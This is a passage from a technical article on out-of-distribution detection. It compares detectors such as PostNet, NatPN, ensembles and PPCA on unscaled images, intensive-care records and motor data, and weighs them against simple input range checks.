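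Four models did not follow the trend. Two of them, an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), do not predict mortality. The autoencoder compresses each record to 15 numbers and rebuilds it from them, and the rebuilding error is the OOD score. PPCA fits a Gaussian distribution to the records and scores each new record by its likelihood. Under a Gaussian, the penalty on a feature grows with the square of its distance from the mean, so PPCA works like a graded range check that also accounts for correlations between features.

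The third was the anchored ensemble, whose training pushes its members to differ. The fourth was Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution for every weight. Its success means little, because its AUROC for predicting death on MIMIC-III was only 62.8, against 84.7 for an ordinary network and 83.7 for the anchored ensemble. Ulmer and colleagues attributed its apparent caution to underfitting.

Success on the scaled features did not carry over to realistic groups of patients. The researchers left one group at a time out of the training data, for instance women, epilepsy patients or emergency admissions, and tested whether each detector flagged that group. Every method failed on every group except newborns, whose features differed most often from those of the other patients. The autoencoder and PPCA failed less badly than the classifiers.

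On emergency admissions, all models but one predicted death with an AUROC of 71 to 75, about ten points below their usual level, and the detectors were barely better than chance at flagging these patients. Part of the drop in mortality prediction may come from the design, since excluding emergency admissions, which make up most of MIMIC-III, removed most of the training data. A hospital that had tested only with scaled features would have chosen PPCA and still missed nearly every unfamiliar group.

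### Images left on the 0-to-255 scale

A more ordinary way to produce an image with impossible pixel values is to forget to divide by 255. The network then receives a picture multiplied by α = 255, far beyond the median α of 8.1 at which Hein's plain CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence on noise. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) introduced this as a test called OODom, for "out-of-domain". The test feeds the network unscaled OOD images from another dataset, such as the house numbers of SVHN.

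Their own method, PostNet, has an encoder network that turns the input into a short vector h, with six numbers by default. For each class c it also learns a probability density over such vectors. Multiplying the density at h by the number N_c of training images in the class gives a pseudo-count, roughly the number of training images of class c that resemble the input. With K classes, the probability of class c is

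p_c = (1 + N_c · density_c(h)) / (K + N_1 · density_1(h) + … + N_K · density_K(h))

With ten classes, if only one has a nonzero pseudo-count and that count is 990, the confidence is 991/1,000, or 99.1%. A count of 1 gives 2/11, or 18.2%, and a count of 0 gives every class 10%. A density must integrate to 1, so learning high values near the training images forces low values elsewhere, and the method needs no OOD images for training. CCU uses a similar idea but estimates its densities on pixels.

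Charpentier's group measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), where precision is the share of accepted inputs that are real. AUC-PR has a different scale from AUROC, and its lowest possible value depends on the numbers of real and OOD inputs. They tested on 12,000 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10. If the OOD inputs were the 26,032 images of SVHN's standard test set, random guessing would score 31.6, and a detector that ranked every OOD image above every real one would score 17.8.

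The table gives AUC-PR for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The second score is the total pseudo-count for PostNet and the prior networks, and the agreement between random versions of the network for dropout. Like PostNet, a prior network predicts a distribution over the class probabilities, but it has to train on OOD examples, here uniform noise with legal pixel values. The two prior networks differ in their loss.

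| Method | Confidence: house numbers, scaled normally | Confidence: unscaled | Second score: scaled normally | Second score: unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 72.9 | 28.3 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| Prior network, KL loss | 59.3 | 17.8 | 58.0 | 20.3 |
| Prior network, reverse KL loss | 67.1 | 17.8 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| PostNet | 72.8 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

The reverse KL prior network scored exactly the calculated minimum on both measures, so it must have ranked practically every unscaled house-number image above every real CIFAR-10 image. Training on noise inside the image space did not help it with inputs outside that space, as one would expect from the results for ACET and outlier exposure.

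Charpentier's group trained one prior network on MNIST with pictures of clothes, instead of noise, as the OOD data. The network detected pictures of clothes perfectly, and unscaled ones with an AUC-PR of 89.0 by confidence. It almost completely failed to detect unscaled Japanese characters, with an AUC-PR of 9.1 by the total count, compared with 78.1 for the same characters at the normal scale. PostNet scored 100.0 on both unscaled sets.

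One result in the paper looks like an artefact. With a larger network, VGG16, dropout had an AUC-PR of 51.39 on scaled house numbers and 51.38 on unscaled ones, despite the factor of 255 between them. Batch normalisation might explain this. If the code computed its mean and standard deviation from the test images, as often happens when a programmer keeps dropout on at test time, the first layers would have cancelled the factor. The experiment would then not have tested the network on scaled inputs in the theorem's sense.

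### Why a density on the features catches distant inputs

The successor paper, *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021), replaced the separate densities for each class with a single one. Its network, NatPN, predicts the class probabilities and the amount of evidence separately, then averages those probabilities with a uniform distribution, using the evidence to set the weights.

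They also proved that the evidence tends to 0 along almost every ray. Their encoder is a ReLU network, so far from the data h follows a straight line, and its length grows without limit if the rows of the encoder's matrix V are linearly independent. The proof also requires the density to have bounded derivatives. Such a density must approach zero far away, because if it kept returning to some fixed height, each return would add at least a fixed amount of probability and the total would exceed 1. Changing each pixel by at most 0.3 can shift h only by a bounded amount, however large α is, so the argument should also cover unprojected adversarial noise. It gives no guarantee for noise tuned inside the image space.

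The theorem concerns the limit as α goes to infinity, and here α is only 255, so PostNet and NatPN are good but not perfect on unscaled images. The table again gives AUC-PR. The motor data are 49 measurements of a motor's electric current, from which the network identifies one of several conditions. "Entropy" is the entropy of the prediction, and "spread or evidence" is the variance between networks for the first two methods and the amount of evidence for the others.

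| Method | CIFAR-10, unscaled images: entropy | Spread or evidence | Motor data, unscaled inputs: entropy | Spread or evidence | Motor data, unseen conditions: entropy | Spread or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 18.4 | 49.7 | 27.0 | 95.3 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Ensemble | 25.3 | 89.2 | 27.2 | 100.0 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| PostNet | 85.9 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 92.6 |
| NatPN | 93.7 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.4 | 79.5 |

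The ensemble detected unscaled motor data perfectly by the spread of its predictions, but ensembles did worse than guessing on the intensive-care records. This is probably partly because the medical test enlarged only one feature and had two classes, while the motor test changed all the inputs together and had nine. Networks trained on the same patients are likely to learn the same direction for a given feature, for example that faster breathing goes with a higher risk of death, so they will agree when that feature becomes enormous. Changing all the inputs, with nine classes to choose from, gives the networks more chances to disagree.

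This weakens the case for using images as a stand-in for unbounded data. A method's result on scaled images depends on how many inputs grow, in what direction, and how many classes there are. Anyone who needs a classifier for unbounded data can run the same test on that data with little compute and get a more relevant result.

The type of prediction matters too. When Charpentier and colleagues had models predict the number of bicycles rented in an hour, the spread of an ordinary ensemble detected unscaled inputs with an AUC-PR of 100.0. A network that predicts a quantity has no softmax to flatten its output, so the members' predictions drift apart in proportion to α. A plausible change in the data was again much harder to detect, with the same ensemble scoring 42.5 on winter days after training on data without winter.

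### What current benchmarks contain

Benchmarks for image classifiers mostly leave such inputs out. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with OpenOOD, a widely used open-source benchmark. They chose eight OOD sets in four groups. Two of the groups were established: "near" (two sets of images from classes similar to those in ImageNet) and "far" (plants, textures and varied objects). The other two, which they added, were "extreme" (handwritten digits and pictures of clothes) and "synthetic". They do not describe any of the sets as scaled out of the legal range.

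The synthetic group comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who call its images "OOD unit-tests". The images do not resemble photographs, and each kind is meant to expose one weakness that might matter in practice, for example after a camera failure. Many detectors did surprisingly badly on them, especially those that work well on natural images. A range check would not catch the pictures from a broken camera, because their pixel values are still valid. Krumpl's group found that results on the extreme and synthetic groups varied more between detectors and training methods than results on the near group did. Unnatural images with valid pixel values can therefore separate detectors that perform similarly on harder natural images.

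### When a range check is enough

A range check is enough to handle impossible pixel values if it runs after every step that could change them and the system rejects any input that fails. Clipping the values into range instead removes the evidence that something went wrong but leaves the network overconfident, as Hein's experiment with clipped noise showed for plain networks.

The check covers only some loading faults. The next table assumes a network that expects values from 0 to 1.

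| Fault | Values that reach the network | Does the range check reject them? |
|---|---|---|
| Code skips the division by 255 | 0 to 255 | Yes, unless the picture is almost black |
| Code divides by 255 twice | 0 to 0.004 | No |
| Code divides a 16-bit scan by 255 | 0 to 257 | Yes, unless the scan is almost black |
| Code divides a 12-bit scan by 65,535 | 0 to 0.06 | No |
| Code swaps red and blue | 0 to 1 | No |

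Two of the faults that pass make the picture much too dark, which corresponds to an α far below 1, so noise at α = 2,000 does not test for them either. A check placed after colour normalisation also misses pictures that skipped normalisation, because their values run from 0 to 1, well within the valid red range of about −2.1 to 2.2 with the usual ImageNet constants.

Range checks are harder to apply to tabular data, because real inputs often lie outside the range seen in training. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 on the training set and noted that real test inputs could fall outside that range. If a new patient comes from the same population as n training patients, the chance that a given feature exceeds the training maximum is at most 1/(n + 1), and the same bound holds for falling below the minimum. For MIMIC-III, with 588 features and about 14,800 training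 stays, a check against the training range could therefore reject up to 7.9% of ordinary patients. The real share would be lower, because many features describe the same vital sign, but still high enough for a hospital to notice.

Limits based on physiology avoid most of these false alarms. They can exclude a heart rate of 800, which is impossible in any patient, but they miss unit errors that stay within the limits. For example, one of the 14 variables is the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, which some systems record as 0.4 and others as 40. If a model uses percentages, a value of 0.4 would fall within limits of 0 to 100, although no patient breathes air with 0.4% oxygen. A stricter rule could catch this error, but only if someone anticipated it.

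A system should sometimes expect values beyond its training range. The Alzheimer's classifier that Hoffmann and Klein studied takes a date as one of its inputs, and every future patient will have a later date than the training patients, so a range check would reject them all. The choice is then between a classifier whose confidence falls as the date gets further from the training dates and a separate model that scores how unfamiliar the input is. The same applies to a classifier that receives its inputs from another network, whose outputs may have no fixed limits.

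For a classifier of ordinary image files, the range check handles impossible inputs better than a detector does, and a good score on noise at α = 2,000 is no reason to prefer one detector over another. The score matters only when the same method will later run on data with unbounded values, and then only as a first screen before a test on that data.
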